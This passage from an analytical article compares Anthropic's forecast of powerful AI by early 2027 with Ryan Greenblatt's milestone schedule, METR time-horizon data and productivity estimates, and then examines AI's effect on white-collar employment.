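Anthropic's confidence is harder to determine. The company wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but the formal submission that the post described said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and his own estimate was 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, those forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.0036.

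Amodei's prediction that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems has already come true. In 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI that works like a smart employee, which he also described, is much further off. In November, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any task.

### Greenblatt's steps to March 2027

Anthropic published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt wrote a schedule that its forecast seemed to require. He started with *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that actual progress by October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025, 27 months before that point. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, those 27 months of progress would have to happen in 17, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its length.

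| Date | What AI should be able to do | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Make research engineers 1.8 times as fast; complete most tasks that take an engineer a day | Roughly on time |
| June 2026 | Make them almost 3 times as fast; complete most two-week tasks | Apparently not reached |
| September 2026 | Make them about 5 times as fast; complete most tasks that take many months | Not reached |
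| October or November 2026 | Usually complete huge software projects that are easy to check | Probably reached |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering | No sign of it |
| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research and development | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Meet the full description of powerful AI | Not yet due |

These steps concern engineering tasks inside an AI company, which are messier than METR's tasks. Greenblatt guessed that AI's time horizon on them was about half METR's figure. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using by March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Half of that is a working day, which is what the first step required. In April, Greenblatt estimated that AI made research engineers about 1.75 times as fast, almost exactly the figure in the schedule. He had expected to see that speedup in December.

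After that, progress fell behind the forecast. METR's time horizon was about 40 hours in November, which implies 20 hours on a company's own tasks. The June step required about 80 hours on those tasks. At the current speed, the two remaining doublings would take until about June 2027, a year later than forecast. OpenAI's agents needed help with more than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, which casts doubt on even the March step.

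The huge software projects are the main exception. Greenblatt's example was rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language from scratch in another language, with similar performance. By April 2026 he thought AI could often complete massive projects of this kind when the results were easy to check. Redwood Research reported that he expected AI to succeed half the time on such projects by the end of the year, even when they would take a person years. So AI has come closest to Anthropic's schedule on work that a program can check, which excludes most office work.

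In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In the autumn he said the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share nearer 50%. By May 2026, eight months after the latest date he had given for 90%, the share was more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. He was right about the direction and far closer than most skeptics, but his dates were too early even for Anthropic.

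Powerful AI by early 2027 now looks very unlikely. Within a few months, AI would have to go from failing many half-day research tasks to running the whole research program. Greenblatt's forecast of the final date therefore looks better than Anthropic's, although progress in early 2026 was much closer to the schedule he had written for Anthropic than to his own expectations.

### What leaders see early

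Company leaders use models that outsiders can't test. Greenblatt complained in April that Mythos Preview seemed much better than any public model, and that almost all the direct evidence of its effect on Anthropic's work came from the company itself. Leaders also see how their staff use each model, including unpublished failures and successes.

Seeing models before the public does is an advantage, but a small one when forecasting something years away. If time horizons double every four months, someone who sees a model four months early sees a horizon twice as long as the public does. That could justify a date a few months earlier than an outsider's. Anthropic made its forecast in March 2025, about a year before its staff had Mythos Preview, so the forecast can't have been based on that model. Other people at Anthropic had access to the same systems, but when Greenblatt wrote his analysis,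 he knew of nobody there except Amodei and Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon.

Inside information can also be misleading. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median respondent thought they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain.

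A simple model shows how far it could overstate it. METR (2026) treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, weighted by the share of time spent on each. If researchers spend a quarter of their time on code and nothing else gets faster, eight times as much code gives

8^0.25 ≈ 1.7

times as much research output. That is close to the estimate in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, where Greenblatt guessed that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making all its staff work about 1.55 times as fast.

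The choice between 4 and 1.55 matters a great deal for the forecast, because powerful AI by early 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development. Greenblatt assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. Faster staff still have to wait for experiments, so he gives their speed an exponent of 0.55:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (staff speed)^0.55 + ⅓

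If staff work four times as fast, AI progress is about 1.76 times as fast. If they work 1.55 times as fast, it is only about 1.18 times as fast. A leader who believes the poll would reasonably expect powerful AI much sooner than one who believes Greenblatt. Greenblatt said that if he accepted the figure of 4, he would expect AI to replace human programmers in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

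### What leaders have to gain

The same leaders need investors and customers to believe that AI will soon do valuable work. Wiblin estimates that the AI industry is spending about $600 billion on data centers and equipment in 2026 and would need about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. Office salaries are one of the few budgets large enough to supply that revenue. At about the time Suleyman was playing down the threat to jobs, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was suggesting that companies treat AI agents like employees, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*.

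Some of these incentives discourage alarming forecasts. Predictions of mass unemployment frighten voters, and the Decoder interviewer suggested that AI leaders had softened their message because of a political backlash. Suleyman denied that his views had changed and pointed to the warnings in a book he wrote three years earlier. Even so, Altman, Amodei and Suleyman all became more reassuring about jobs within about a month of each other, while AI was improving quickly. All three now say roughly that AI will soon be extremely capable and that few people will lose their jobs, which is the most convenient message for an AI company.

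A leader with a motive for making a forecast can still be right. Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it warned that AI might soon improve itself, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also urged an industry-wide pause in development. A company that cared only about its share price would probably not have asked for a pause. Still, the incentives are a good reason to give measurements more weight than a leader's confidence.

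### The last tenth of a job

Amodei's remarks about office jobs have changed more than his view of AI has. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year later he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10% and become far more productive.

Whether that saves the job depends on how the remaining work fits together and how much more of it customers want. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examines both questions in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. He argues that it is a mistake to treat a job as a checklist and cross out the tasks AI can do, because in many jobs one poorly done task spoils the whole product. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend more time on strategy, and becomes more valuable if strategy was what limited the quality of the service.

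A rough calculation shows how much demand would have to grow:

staff needed = growth in demand × share of the work left to people

If AI does 90% of the work on each case, a firm with three times as many cases needs 30% of its former staff. If its lawyers also spend twice as long on their part of each case, it needs 60%. Even then, it would need five times as many cases to keep everyone, so Amodei's optimistic version is possible but requires a very large increase in demand.

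Gans's example of an accounting clerk shows that pay and employment can move in opposite directions. If software does the routine bookkeeping, the clerk handles the remaining exceptions, difficult problems and clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while the number of clerks falls. In other occupations, AI may take over the most expert task, which would open the job to more people and push wages down.

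The last tenth can also delay adoption. While people still do part of the job, a firm can't simply replace a worker with an agent. It has to decide who handles the exceptions, who checks the AI and who answers for mistakes. Gans notes that automating one task changes the value of automating the next, so firms may adopt several tools together. An owner might therefore change little for years and then reorganize a whole department at once.

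Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan extend this argument to the whole economy in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by changes in people and organizations. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In July, Narayanan had argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI began to improve itself.

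Adoption can be fast. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic merged, and 15 months later it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic is an unusually favorable case, because its staff understand the technology and already work on computers. But many law and accounting firms also do their work on computers, so they may not need decades to change if agents become reliable enough to use without constant checking. The economists' comparison with electricity, which required new wiring and redesigned factories, probably overstates the delay for remote work.

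### The missing white-collar jobs

The strongest employment evidence of 2026 comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US. Axios reports in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

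That pattern is what one would expect if firms were using AI to avoid recruiting juniors. But the timing doesn't fit AI as the only cause. Employment began to fall more than two years before agents could do much office work on their own. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have reduced office hiring without AI.

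The 1.5 million is the difference between actual employment and an extended trend, not a count of jobs that once existed, so a different starting year would give a different number. Because the gap consists of people who were never hired, there are few individual decisions to examine. Firms usually don't have to explain why they left posts unadvertised, though they may give a reason for layoffs.

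Some scenarios include much larger job losses. *What happens to jobs if AI gets very good, very fast?* (Jassem, 2026) describes Anthropic research on how AI could eliminate one in five white-collar jobs in four years. This projection assumes that AI improves very quickly, and it can't help explain the current shortfall in jobs.

Employment figures can understate automation as well as exaggerate it. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and routine debugging and spends the time saved improving a tool. The job has changed considerably, but the payroll records don't change. To separate AI's effect from that of interest rates, researchers would need to know which firms adopted AI, when, and how their staff spent their time before and after. They would then need to compare those firms with similar ones that hadn't adopted it.
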